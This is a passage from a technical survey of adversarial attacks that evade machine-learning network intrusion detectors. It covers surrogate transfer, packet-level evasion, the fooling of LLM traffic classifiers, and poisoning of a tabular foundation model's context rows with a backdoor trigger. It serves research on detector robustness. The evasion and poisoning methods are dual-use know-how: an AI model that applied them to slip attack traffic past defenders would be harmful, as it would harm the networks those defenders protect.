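| None | 454.5 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Rate one higher or lower | 455.5 or 453.5 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Mean size one higher or lower | 454.5 | 101 or 99 | 0.9 |
| Last packet sent 0.03 s later | 448.4 | 100 | 0.1 |

The score doesn't respond to small changes in either feature, so the gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't change the row. Yet a delay of 0.03 seconds, which lowers the rate by just over 1%, turns the alarm off.

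A query attack can find this weakness if its test step is wide enough. With a step of 1 byte per second, ZOO measures a slope of zero. With a step of 5, the scores at 459.5 and 449.5 give a slope of (0.9 − 0.1) / 10 = 0.08, so ZOO lowers the rate. Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, saw a similar effect when they ran ZOO on a decision tree for IoT traffic. Widening the step from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the success rate from under 5% to 27.84%.

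### Finding the nearest evasion exactly

An attacker who has the trees can use a better method than testing steps. A tree's output changes only at its thresholds, so the attacker needs to consider only the intervals between them. In the example, the flow can reach a benign leaf if its rate falls by 4.5 bytes per second or its mean packet size rises by 20 bytes. If these two units count equally, lowering the rate is the smallest change that evades detection.

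A large ensemble has far too many combinations to list. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. Each threshold test gets a variable that is 1 if the altered row passes and 0 if it fails. Constraints keep the tests consistent, since a rate below 300 is also below 450.
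2. Each leaf gets a variable too. Exactly one leaf per tree is active, and it must match the results of the tests.
3. The values of the active leaves must add up to the wrong label.
4. A solver finds the combination that needs the smallest change to the row.

The program can also include some domain rules, such as requiring each record to have exactly one protocol. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) explains that if the solver proves no solution exists, no permitted change fools the model. The problem is NP-complete, so some ensembles may be impractical to search, but the solver handled the ordinary ones that Kantchelian and colleagues tested.

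Their test used handwritten 2s and 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest mislabelled only 0.25% and 0.20% of the test images, but smaller changes were enough to fool them than any other model tested, under each of four distance measures. A model is therefore not safe just because it has no gradient. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trees, because the team attacked the neural network with a gradient search that may have missed smaller changes that would have worked, so the network could be weaker than it looked. The pixels were also free to change independently, so the distances are little guide to flow records.

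An attacker without access to the target's trees could run the exact search on a surrogate ensemble. Most researchers instead use a neural surrogate, whose gradients make standard attacks easy to run.

### From a neural network to other models

In 2024, Alhussien and colleagues tested whether validity rules affect how well attacks transfer between models. They trained neural networks on a balanced sample of 35,628 flows from UNSW-NB15. Their rules prevented changes to the protocol, service and connection state, kept values within their range, and preserved relations between features. Altered features also had to keep roughly their original mean and spread.

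One of their attacks was DeepFool, which treats the decision boundary as locally flat and steps just across it. Without the rules, it succeeded on 99.99% of flows. The same examples fooled a second network 99.80% of the time, but that network differed from the first only in its training algorithm. Few of the examples fooled a deep belief network, which has a different structure. The team concluded that transfer depends on how similar the two models are.

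With the rules, DeepFool almost never fooled even the network it was attacking, so it produced few successful examples to transfer. The rules were applied after each attack step, and the corrections may have reversed many of DeepFool's changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded 42.20% of the time, down from 99.30%, and its examples continued to fool the similar network. Even with the corrections, only 80.88% of DeepFool's examples and 75.85% of Carlini–Wagner's counted as valid.

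The team also took examples that ZOO had prepared on a decision tree and tried them on other models. With the rules applied, 19.5% fooled the tree, but under 2% fooled a gradient-boosted ensemble and under 1% fooled a neural network.

In September 2026, Alatawi found much stronger transfer between different kinds of model. The surrogate was a neural network with two hidden layers, and the targets were trained on the same dataset, NF-UQ-NIDS, with the same features. For PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, the median success rates across the models were between 82% and 88%. The L2 Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 47%, while the L∞ version and JSMA had the lowest medians. The experiment did not enforce protocol rules, and Alatawi describes it as a test of feature-level robustness, not of attacks that someone could carry out with packets.

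The targets differed greatly. The test mixed 205,224 altered attack records with 230,879 unaltered ones, so the published detection rates imply a success rate for each model, averaged over all eight attacks:

| Model | Share of altered attacks labelled normal |
|---|---|
| Surrogate network | about 82% |
| Random forest | about 71% |
| XGBoost | about 52% |
| A second neural network | about 32% |
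| LightGBM | about 25% |

Similarity between models doesn't by itself explain these figures. The examples transferred better to the forest than to another neural network, and the figures for XGBoost and LightGBM, both gradient-boosted trees, differed by a factor of two. There were similarly large differences between neural networks on the same data in the tests with CAA.

The study's abstract gives a mean success rate of 41%, but its main text gives 56%, which is consistent with the detection rates. The study counts any altered attack that the model labels normal as a success, even if the model had already missed the original. This matters most for weak models such as linear discriminant analysis, which missed 57% of the unaltered attacks.

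### When the surrogate survives its own attack

In the June 2026 comparison by Raj and colleagues, the surrogate still classified 95.5% of the altered rows correctly under the FGSM attack (ε = 0.01) that lowered the random forest's accuracy by 73 percentage points. Both models had learned from the same data and features. The paper calls the surrogate a convolutional network, though it consists of six fully connected layers.

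At most 4.5% of the rows fooled the surrogate, so transfer can explain only a small part of the forest's errors. The forest may simply be sensitive to small changes in any direction.

Judging by its scores, the forest may have labelled almost everything benign. Benign flows make up 66,299 of the 246,283 test rows, so a model that called everything benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 11.4%. The forest scored 26.8% and 11.6%. However, Raj and colleagues write that its classification of benign traffic failed.

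The flow identifier may be the cause. The team replaced each identifier with an arbitrary number. If there were a million of these numbers, evenly used, a change of a hundredth of a standard deviation would move a flow's number past about 2,900 others. A forest that had learned which numbers belonged to which attack would then match the flow to the wrong group.

Raj and colleagues recommend neural networks over forests for production use, partly because of this result. But with PGD at ε = 0.1, the accuracy of all three of their models fell to 28–30%. They acknowledge that FGSM and PGD produce broken packets, so the experiment does not show which model is easiest to evade with real traffic.

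### Trees as the surrogate

In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) prepared examples on XGBoost and tested them on other models trained on the same data. PGD needs a gradient, which XGBoost doesn't provide, so Li estimated one by raising each feature by a thousandth of its range and measuring how the loss changed. For a byte count that ranges up to 100,000, this step is 100 bytes, which may be enough to cross a few of the trees' split thresholds.

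The attack changed only features that the sender controls directly, which in NSL-KDD are 20 of the 41. It left the rest unchanged, including some calculated from the features it altered. In UNSW-NB15, for example, it could raise the sender's byte count but could not update the matching byte rate. Li says the examples may not obey such relations and may contain fractional packet counts.

The table shows how often each target gave the same label as XGBoost on unaltered rows, and how often the examples fooled it:

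| Dataset | LightGBM: agreement | LightGBM: fooled | Neural network: agreement | Neural network: fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 89% | 32% | 82% | 1% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 91% | 33% | 85% | 6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 98% | 48% | 88% | 22% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 93% | 8% | 84% | 1% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 90% | 44% | 81% | 4% |

The examples transferred far better to LightGBM than to the neural network. An attack on a tree changes the features whose values are near a threshold, and a smoother model's output may barely change in response. FGSM on a neural surrogate changes every feature, so it has many chances to cross a threshold in a forest. This could explain why Alatawi saw strong transfer from a network to trees while Li saw little from trees to a network, but nobody has tested it.

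Li uses agreement between models as a rough measure of their similarity, and it does distinguish the two targets. It explains much less about how LightGBM's results differ between datasets. On RT-IoT2022, LightGBM agreed with XGBoost more often than on HIKARI-2021 but was fooled far less.

That pattern fails completely for large language models. Li also gave seven of them a short text description of each flow and asked for a label. They agreed with XGBoost on only 25% to 68% of rows, yet the examples fooled them 29% to 69% of the time on average, depending on the dataset. The size of the change hardly mattered. On CIC-IDS-2018, changes of up to 1% of each feature's range fooled them 71% of the time, and changes of up to 50% fooled them 76%.

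The choice of surrogate hardly mattered either. In a smaller test, examples from XGBoost, a neural network and logistic regression all fooled the language models about 50% of the time. The surrogate mattered more in *NetGuise* (2026), which disguises traffic to get past censors. One surrogate produced a success rate of 84.2% against a classifier, and another produced 72.6%. If neither the source nor the size of a change makes much difference, the language models may react to almost any change. Random changes of the same size would test this.

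### Foundation models and a test with random noise

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) ran that test on tabular foundation models, a newer kind of classifier. These models first learn from a large collection of tables. To classify a new row, they read a set of labelled rows as context and predict the label without further training. An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), had found that two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, resisted evasion poorly.

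The November 2026 study compared TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL with XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 and on N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from smart devices infected by botnets. Each run used 2,000 labelled rows and 1,000 test rows. For each model, the team trained a neural surrogate to imitate its probability outputs, and the surrogate gave the same label as the model on 98% to 99% of unaltered rows. They then used a version of PGD on the surrogate to alter rows and tested those rows on the original model. The attacker needs the model's probabilities, which most outsiders couldn't get, but not its parameters.

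For comparison, the team gave each model rows with random noise of up to the same ε. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack's largest advantage over noise was 38.0 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5 and 38.5 for XGBoost. For TabICL, the advantage was 35.1 points at ε = 0.05 but only 0.6 points at ε = 0.5, because noise alone changed almost as many predictions as the attack did. Without this comparison, the high success rate at ε = 0.5 would have made the attack seem very effective.

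On N-BaIoT, the attack's advantage over noise reached 54.3 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5, 51.4 for TabICL and 52.0 for XGBoost. At ε = 0.5, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's predictions, while noise changed 26.1%. The attack directions computed on the surrogates therefore also affected the targets' predictions, including those of XGBoost, which is a tree ensemble.

These rates count every correctly classified row whose prediction changed, so they may include benign flows that became false alarms. The attack could also change every feature and did not follow protocol rules. Nassiri and colleagues warn that their results show a weakness in the models but do not establish that real traffic could produce the altered rows.

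An attacker can also tamper with the context. After the team added a fixed pattern to 10 of the 2,000 context rows from CIC-IDS2017 and labelled them benign, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of malicious flows with that pattern as benign, and TabICL 99.7%. This attack requires write access to the labelled data, so it is a different threat from disguising a flow.

### Two models that learn from one dataset

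The transfer experiments share more between surrogate and target than an outsider could expect:

| Study | Surrogate | What surrogate and target share | Were the altered rows valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhussien and colleagues | Neural network or decision tree | dataset and features | mostly, under the team's own rules |
| Alatawi | Neural network | dataset and features | no rules enforced |
| Raj and colleagues | Neural network | dataset and features | no, the team expects broken packets |
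| Li | XGBoost, mainly | dataset and features | not necessarily, only the choice of columns was restricted |
| Nassiri and colleagues | Neural network | features and the target's probabilities | no rules enforced |

A shared dataset matters because many traffic datasets contain shortcuts. Nassiri and colleagues tested how well a single threshold on one feature separates attacks from benign traffic. In CIC-IDS2017, this was more than 97% accurate for each of seven features, all related to packet length. In N-BaIoT, it was 98.9% accurate for one timing feature. Two models trained on such a dataset will probably rely on the same features and set similar thresholds.

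Suppose two detectors are trained on the same dataset, and one raises an alarm above 450 bytes per second and the other above 440. An attacker who slows a flow from 500 to 430 evades both, for a transfer rate of 100%. A third detector, trained on a quieter network, might have a threshold of 200 and still raise an alarm. The attack transfers between the first two because they learned the same shortcut from the same data. Sheatsley and colleagues' high transfer rates on separate fifths of a dataset could have the same explanation, because each fifth contains the same shortcuts.

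Nassiri and colleagues removed the features that passed their 97% test, so their results depend less on such shortcuts, though weaker ones and combinations of features could remain. XGBoost was still vulnerable, which suggests the problem isn't limited to a few poorly chosen features. But their surrogate was trained to copy the target's outputs, so this evidence doesn't apply to an attacker who has never queried the detector.

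High transfer rates show that keeping a model's parameters secret offers little protection if the attacker has its training data and feature list. None of these five studies ran the test needed to learn what an outsider could achieve, which would involve training the surrogate on one network's traffic and the target on another's, using valid rows, and comparing the attack with random noise.

A low transfer rate for one attack does not prove that a model is safe. Alatawi's models withstood most examples made with JSMA, but examples made with PGD on the same surrogate fooled most of the models.

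## Experiments that change packets instead of feature values

Packet-level experiments follow the order of a real attack, from packets to features to a label:

1. Researchers change a recording of malicious traffic, usually by delaying packets, padding them or adding new ones.
2. A feature extractor computes new rows from the changed traffic.
3. The detector classifies those rows.
4. The researchers check that the changed traffic still carries out the attack.

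Changing packets and recomputing the features gives stronger evidence than editing a row. Suppose the client that sends 10 packets in 2 seconds delays the last one by a second. The extractor then reports a duration of 3 seconds, rates of 3.3 packets and 333 bytes per second, and a mean gap of 0.33 seconds. These columns stay consistent without hand-written rules, and the row includes every side effect of the delay. If the detector labels this row benign, real packets can produce that evasion.

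By contrast, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves the changeable features of each attack flow part of the way towards the average benign flow. At full strength, a flood and a port scan have identical values in all those features. According to the study, its constraints do not guarantee that anyone could send such a flow.

Researchers differ most in the fourth step. Some assume that the attack still works because they didn't change the packets' contents. Others replay the changed packets in a test network and observe the result, which is better evidence. But a replay sends a fixed sequence of packets, while a real attack tool reacts to the target's responses. The best test would run the attack against a working target and change the packets during the attack.

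### Searching for traffic that matches a benign-looking row

*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first systematic study of packet-level attacks by an attacker who cannot inspect the classifier or see its output. The main experiments assume the attacker knows which features the detector computes, since developers often publish them.

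Searching directly for suitable packets is hard because the extractor has no gradient and many choices are discrete. Han and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. They first train a generative adversarial network to turn malicious rows into rows that look benign but stay close to the originals. These rows are only targets and need not correspond to any packets.

Particle swarm optimisation then searches for traffic whose features are close to the targets. It moves many candidate solutions through the search space, drawing each towards the best positions that it and the group have found. Here a candidate specifies the sending time of every original packet and the number, timing and form of any added packets. The program rebuilds the traffic from each candidate, extracts its features and measures how far they are from the targets.

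The original packets keep their order and contents, and the added packets are meant to have no effect on the victim. Under the larger of two budgets, the attacker can add one packet for every two original ones and take up to five times as long.

The main target was Kitsune, a NIDS that updates its statistics with every packet. It scores them with autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and do badly on anything unusual. The table shows the percentage of previously flagged malicious packets that Kitsune no longer flagged:

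| Malicious traffic | Attacker knows all the features | Attacker knows none |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | 99.4 | 83.5 |
| Fuzzing (random requests that look for faults) | 98.7 | 82.7 |
| Port scan | 97.7 | 35.6 |
| Flood using a device-discovery protocol | 78.5 | 53.2 |
| Password guessing | 71.8 | 49.5 |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.9 | 33.1 |

An attacker who doesn't know the features can substitute a list of commonly used ones. That worked fairly well for the botnet but poorly for the port scan.

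In the distributed denial-of-service traffic, the adversarial attack lowered Kitsune's anomaly score by more than 99.99% on average, yet 44% of the packets still raised an alarm. The score had started many orders of magnitude higher than for the other kinds of malicious traffic. A large drop in a detector's score therefore does not guarantee evasion.

Even a 99.4% evasion rate may not be enough to keep the attack hidden. Kitsune originally detected about 92% of the 8,079 malicious packets in the botnet capture. If 0.6% of those detected packets still raise an alarm, the defender gets roughly 40 alerts.

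This study's widely quoted result, evasion above 97% in half the cases, also applies only to Kitsune. Han and colleagues also tested six classifiers on flow records from CICFlowMeter. Evasion averaged 45% for the botnet and 37% for distributed denial of service, compared with 56% and 57% when the same six types of classifier used Kitsune's features. Individual results on flow records ranged from 26% to 85%.

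An older attack that had access to the detector's scores did worse than the new attack in all of these tests. For example, against a neural network using Kitsune's features, the older attack hid 10.6% of the botnet traffic and the new one hid 45.2%. As in the tabular benchmarks, these rates depend on how good the search is as well as on the detector.

To check that the attacks still worked, the team replayed both the original and the changed traffic in a simulated network. In the botnet capture, an infected machine scans its local network and finds eight open devices, so the changed scan had to find eight too. The final effect stayed the same for all six kinds of traffic. The floods lost some bandwidth, within the limit set by the time budget, which let changed traffic last up to five times as long as the original. At that limit, a flood would deliver its original packets at a fifth of the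 speed, which might not overwhelm a larger target.

The attack also works offline, on a complete recording. On a live network, other people's traffic could alter features that combine all connections to one destination. Han and colleagues expect little disruption because Kitsune has no features based on the destination alone. Some NSL-KDD features do count other connections to the same server, so this reasoning would not apply to a detector that uses them.

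### Asking a solver whether the packets exist

Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, also start from a row that would fool the classifier. But they use a solver to check whether the attacker could send packets that would produce the important parts of that row. The solver takes a list of arithmetic and logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or reports that none exist.

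Their tool, PANTS, works as follows:

1. PGD or the query attack ZOO proposes an adversarial row.
2. PANTS ranks the features by how much the attack changed them.
3. It asks the solver for a packet sequence that matches the first feature, then the first two, and so on. If a feature makes the conditions impossible, PANTS drops it and tries the next.
4. It extracts features from each sequence it found and classifies them again.

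Suppose the client in the running example can pad its packets and stretch the flow by up to 20%, to 2.4 seconds. PGD outputs a mean packet size of 120 bytes and a rate of 400 bytes per second. Adding 200 bytes of padding achieves that mean, but the flow then totals 1,200 bytes, which would take 3 seconds at 400 bytes per second. No allowed packet sequence meets both targets, so the tool keeps the mean and abandons the rate.

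With the linear weights used earlier, the two proposed changes would lower the malice score by 1.0. The actual packets lower it by 0.4 if the client uses the full delay and leave it unchanged if the client uses no delay. Step 4 is necessary because a packet sequence that matches only some of the proposed features may no longer fool the classifier.

Adding packets makes the search much harder because they can go anywhere in the flow. For a flow of 10 packets and up to 20 additions, checking every arrangement would take about 85 million runs of the solver. Jin and Apostolaki instead divide long flows into chunks and add packets only at the end of each chunk, so their search can fail even when a suitable sequence exists.

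They tested two attackers, both with full knowledge of the classifier. One controls an end of the connection and can delay its packets by a total of up to 20% of the flow's duration, pad up to 20% of them, and add up to 20 new packets. The other sits between the two ends and can only delay packets in one direction, with the same limit on delay.

PANTS had a median success rate of 35.31% across all cases, compared with 19.57% for Amoeba and 10.31% for BAP, two earlier tools. According to the paper's summary, PANTS is 70% more likely to succeed than Amoeba and two times more likely than BAP. The medians differ by more, 80% and a factor of 3.4, so the summary may be based on comparisons within each case. BAP ran only on the two types of neural network that read packets directly, so its median covers fewer cases.

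Success rates varied widely around the median. On a task that identifies mobile apps, the end-host attacker fooled a random forest 66.5% of the time, an ordinary neural network 81.1%, a convolutional network 94.3% and a transformer 99.8%. The attacker who could only delay packets succeeded far less often.

The altered traffic also transferred between models, but unevenly. Sequences made for the convolutional network, which reads packet sizes and times, fooled the ordinary network 93% of the time. Sequences made for the ordinary network fooled the convolutional one 36% of the time. The ordinary network reads computed statistics, so an attack on it may adjust only those statistics and leave most of the sequence similar to the convolutional network's training data. All the models were trained on the same dataset, as in most other transfer experiments.

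These classifiers identify apps, VPN traffic and video quality, so the success rates don't directly measure how well the attacks work on intrusion detectors. Jin and Apostolaki also counted altered traffic as still working if it stayed within the limits on delay, padding and added packets, without sending it. A limit on total delay can allow a two-minute silence in a ten-minute phone call, which would make the call unusable.

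### Changes that disappear when the packets are saved

PANDA, an attack by Swain and colleagues, converts 235 packets into a square image. Each row encodes one packet's addresses, ports, length and timing as 235 bits. Software can decode the image back into packets, so the attack can use FGSM to change the image, with a mask that limits the changes to the timing bits.

In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) saved traffic altered in this way as packet captures and read it back in. The altered images clearly shifted the autoencoder's score while they were still in memory, but after saving and reloading, the score returned almost to that of the original malicious traffic. The attack and model were the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the conversion to packets.

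Bunzel and Siwakoti explain that the capture format stores gaps in whole microseconds and that timestamps must move forward, which undoes part of the change. The attack's step size may also contribute. With ε = 0.5, FGSM can turn a bit of 0 or 1 into 0.5, which no packet field can hold. Decoding must then convert it to 0 or 1, which may restore the original bit.

Swain and colleagues reported that PANDA's traces reliably evaded the autoencoder and also fooled other detectors. The round trip shows that a reversible encoding can't replace the second step of a packet-level experiment, in which the extractor reads the finished packets. It doesn't show that timing attacks fail in general.

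### Packets already sent

An attacker working from a recording can look at the whole exchange before choosing the first packet's size. On a live connection, the attacker has to send each packet without knowing what will follow, and can't wait to see the whole exchange because the server responds only after the client's packets arrive.

*NetGuise* measures how much this restriction hinders traffic meant to get past a censor. Its program can pad and delay packets but can't remove, split or reorder them. It succeeds if the censor's classifier labels the first 30 packets as traffic from a particular permitted application. The program trains on its own surrogate models and never queries the censor's classifier.

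| Information available for each packet | VPN traffic | Mobile app traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 packets | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Only the packets so far | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| None, using BAP's prepared changes | 15.5% | 4.1% |

The first two rows both describe valid packet sequences, so realisability doesn't explain the difference between them. An experiment on complete recordings can therefore greatly overestimate what an attacker could do live, even if every altered packet is possible.

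The *NetGuise* program can also alter traffic in both directions, because a cooperating relay beyond the censor shapes the traffic coming back. Most intruders can't do this, since someone attacking a server controls only the packets sent to it, not the size and timing of its replies. However, evading a censor is a stricter target, because an intruder only needs the detector to label the traffic "benign".

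An attacker can avoid the problem by preparing a change that doesn't depend on the flow. *Adversarial Network Traffic* (2020) adds such changes, called universal perturbations, to live traffic without buffering the packets first. The idea resembles the adversarial sketches that Sheatsley and colleagues built for feature vectors. BAP's low rates in the table suggest that ignoring the flow can make such an attack much less effective.

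An attacker can also predict the rest of the flow. Ennaji and colleagues summarise a 2022 attack by Tan and colleagues that alters packets as they leave. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as measurements arrive, predicts the features of the unfinished flow. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, then chooses among a fixed set of changes to the next packet. The attack evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

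That is far above the live rates for *NetGuise*, but Tan and colleagues' agent learned from the classifier's decisions, which an outsider may not see. The two attacks also had different goals and used different traffic, so the figures don't show which approach is better.

### Rebuilding a flow one packet at a time

You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLAA*, also use reinforcement learning. Their agent goes through a malicious flow and alters each packet's header length, payload length, flags and the gap before it. After every packet, the program recomputes the flow's statistics and gives the agent a reward with two parts:

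reward = α₁ · (progress towards a benign label) + α₂ · (preservation of the attack)

The second part penalises the agent for moving the traffic rate away from the original or adding a lot of padding. The rules allow the agent to lengthen a header or payload but not shorten one, so the original content stays in place. It also keeps every original flag and can add new ones.

The evasion rate averaged 92.78% across five kinds of attack and six classifiers. The lowest rate was 87.4%, for slow denial of service against a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the highest was 96.9%, for password guessing against logistic regression. Random forests were only slightly harder to evade than neural networks, with rates between 87.6% and 92.5%.

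The attack by You et al. needs more access than their threat model suggests. They assume that the attacker doesn't know the detector's features, but the agent's view of the flow consists of those features, and its reward uses the detector's class probabilities. Training took about 4,000 rounds, each with an output for every packet, so a 10-packet flow would require about 40,000 outputs from the detector or a close copy of it.

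The evidence that the attacks still work is weaker than in Han and colleagues' study because it relies on the padding rules and the reward instead of replay. Even if the agent keeps a TCP packet's original flags, adding a reset flag can close the connection that the attack depends on.

Evading a classifier can conflict with keeping the attack working. Slow denial of service, for example, depends on a low traffic rate, but padding raises the rate. The agent can compensate by waiting longer between packets, but the rate in the successful examples still differed from the original by 33% to 63% on average, depending on the classifier.

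Password guessing had a similar problem. Against a network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers, the rate of the successful examples differed from the original rate by 76% on average. You et al. suggest that slowing down helps this attack evade detection. If the examples were all slower, the guessing ran at about a quarter of its original speed. A patient attacker might accept that, but the examples no longer meet the team's own requirement that this attack keep a high rate.

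The NSL-KDD results are the hardest to interpret as packet-level evidence because the four packet properties that the agent changes don't determine that dataset's payload features or its statistics on other connections. The flow statistics of CIC-IDS2017 fit the method much better. You et al. acknowledge that their evaluation relies heavily on datasets and plan to move to real malicious traffic.

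### Moving packets between time windows

Ennaji and colleagues' timing attack on industrial networks shifts packets into neighbouring windows and requires the least access to the detector. The attacker makes no queries and trains no surrogate, but needs an estimate of where the detector's windows begin and end.

The experiment uses packets from two datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense, grouped into two-second windows. It computes five features for each flow in each window: packet count, total bytes, duration, and the mean and spread of the gaps between packets. After the attack, it assigns the packets to windows again and recomputes the features. The flow's own variation in timing and a general cap both limit how far each packet can move.

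With the general limit at 1 second, the percentage of detected windows that escaped was as follows:

| Traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ToN-IoT, scanning | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22.5 | 23.5 | 17.0 |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6.1 | 40.7 | 5.6 |
| DataSense, password guessing | 28.8 | 65.0 | 26.5 |
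| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 86.7 | 96.3 | 84.5 |

The two denial-of-service rows differ so much because DataSense's version is the slow attack Slowloris. It spreads few packets over many windows, so moving one packet can change a window's statistics considerably, while a few packets more or less hardly matter in a window of thousands. A single success rate for "timing attacks" would hide this dependence on the traffic.

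Part of the attack's success on slow traffic comes from windows that it emptied. An empty window produces no row, so the main score counts it as an evasion even though the detector never labelled it benign. Its original packets now belong to a neighbouring window, which the detector may still flag. Ennaji and colleagues therefore also calculate success using only the windows that still contain packets.

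Some of the averages are also unstable. The neural network's 65.0% average for password guessing has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across five repetitions. Its higher rates may partly reflect a weaker model, since it was less accurate than the other models on several kinds of traffic before the attack.

For comparison, Ennaji and colleagues ran an attack that edits the five features directly and queries the detector after each change. On the backdoor traffic, it succeeded substantially more often than the timing attack, which had a 22.5% success rate against the same random forest. But the feature-editing attack needed 29,120 queries and could choose values that no traffic would produce.

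They estimated how often attacks produce impossible values by checking whether each window's packet count, duration and gaps fit together. Roughly 44% to 67% of windows failed this check when attacks edited features. With the timing attack, 2.6% to 15.1% of backdoor windows failed, and up to 47.7% of ransomware windows. The extractor computed the timing attack's rows from packets with definite timestamps, so none of them should contain impossible values. The check must therefore reject some possible rows, perhaps windows with only one or two packets, and may also overstate the problem for the edited features.

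An earlier timing attack, TANTRA, had a much higher reported success rate. According to Ennaji and colleagues, it learns the gaps between packets in a network's benign traffic and sends the attack's packets with similar gaps. Its average evasion rate was 99.99% across eight attacks and three anomaly detectors. The attacker needs a recording of the target network's benign traffic. TANTRA also sets no limit on how far a packet can move from its original time, which could seriously disrupt an attack that depends on speed.

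The newer attack shifts each packet by at most 1 second, so it is less likely to seriously disrupt a backdoor or a slow scan. But the team did not replay the traffic to check this. They inferred that it still worked because the packets' contents and order were unchanged. Larger shifts were also easier to detect. When the general limit rose from 0.1 to 1 second, the share of backdoor traffic that passed four timing checks combined fell from 83.6% to 34.0%.

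### What one success means

These experiments measure success in different units:

| Study | One success | Access to the detector | Evidence that the traffic still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | a flagged packet escapes | none, but features known in the main test | replay in a simulated network |
| Jin and Apostolaki | a flow gets a wrong label | full | limits on the changes |
| *NetGuise* | 30 packets pass as a chosen application | none | replay and protocol checks |
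| You and colleagues | a flagged flow gets the label "benign" | features and class probabilities | padding rules and a reward |
| Ennaji and colleagues | a flagged window gets the label "benign" or disappears | none, but approximate window times | unchanged contents and order |

None of the success rates above measures the chance that an entire attack goes unnoticed. An attack usually consists of many packets, windows or flows, and one alarm may be enough to expose it. Suppose a backdoor is active for 20 windows and each has a 90% chance of going undetected. If detections are independent, all 20 windows go undetected only 12% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because windows from one attack resemble each other, so the figure could be much higher.

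## Training and filtering against adversarial traffic

Defenders can train a detector on adversarial examples, but this takes many examples, and finding packets that evade a detector is slow. Editing rows with PGD is much faster, even if no network could produce most of the results. Testing whether these rows are good enough for training would also help show how far image attacks carry over to traffic. If training on impossible rows protects a detector against rows that real traffic can produce, the two kinds of attack probably exploit the same weakness.

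### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, looks for the parameters that give the lowest loss after an attacker has done their worst to every example:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training examples, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is normal training on the altered rows with their correct labels. The two steps alternate, so each round of attacks targets the latest version of the model.

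Suppose a detector raises an alarm above 450 bytes per second, and an attacker can change a flow's rate by up to 100. A malicious flow at 500 can slow down to 400 and escape detection. Training on the slower flow lowers the threshold below 400. If many benign flows run at 420, they now cause false alarms, unless the model learns to use another feature that separates the two classes.

The formula doesn't require x + δ to be a valid row. S is usually just a distance limit, as it is for images.

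Adversarial training needs roughly 8 to 10 times as much computation as normal training. It also needs gradients, which tree ensembles lack. For a random forest, defenders can instead use adversarial retraining, in which they generate a fixed set of adversarial examples, add them to the training data and train the forest again.

### Impossible examples against possible ones

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* compares training on quickly generated adversarial examples with training on realistic ones for text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. PGD altered a botnet row in 0.12 seconds, while FENCE, Chernikova and Oprea's attack that adds whole connections, took 0.95 seconds. For malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example and the realistic attack, AIMED, took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, generating 1,500 malware examples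 takes 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED.

AIMED is slow because it edits the program files themselves and runs each altered program in an isolated environment to check that it still works. The realistic attack on text replaces words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one misspells them. A spell checker filtered out 87% of the successful misspelled examples, but only 7% of those with synonyms.

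The table shows the percentage of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly:

| Data | Normal training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News stories | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
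| Virut botnet | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For botnet traffic, training on unrealistic adversarial examples protected the model as well as training on realistic ones. None of the PGD examples satisfied the domain constraints, yet training on them stopped every FENCE attack. Unrealistic examples gave partial protection for text and almost none for malware.

Using more examples did not close the gap. Quadrupling the number of misspelled texts brought no further gain, and neither did increasing the number of altered malware rows from 1,500 to 6,000. The team concludes that if unrealistic examples don't help in small numbers, adding more won't help either.

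The team also trained the malware detector on rows from a genetic search that satisfied every constraint they had listed. This did not help against AIMED, where accuracy was 75.8%, slightly below that of the original model. Satisfying the constraints did not guarantee that a working program could produce the rows.

### Why the botnet detector benefited

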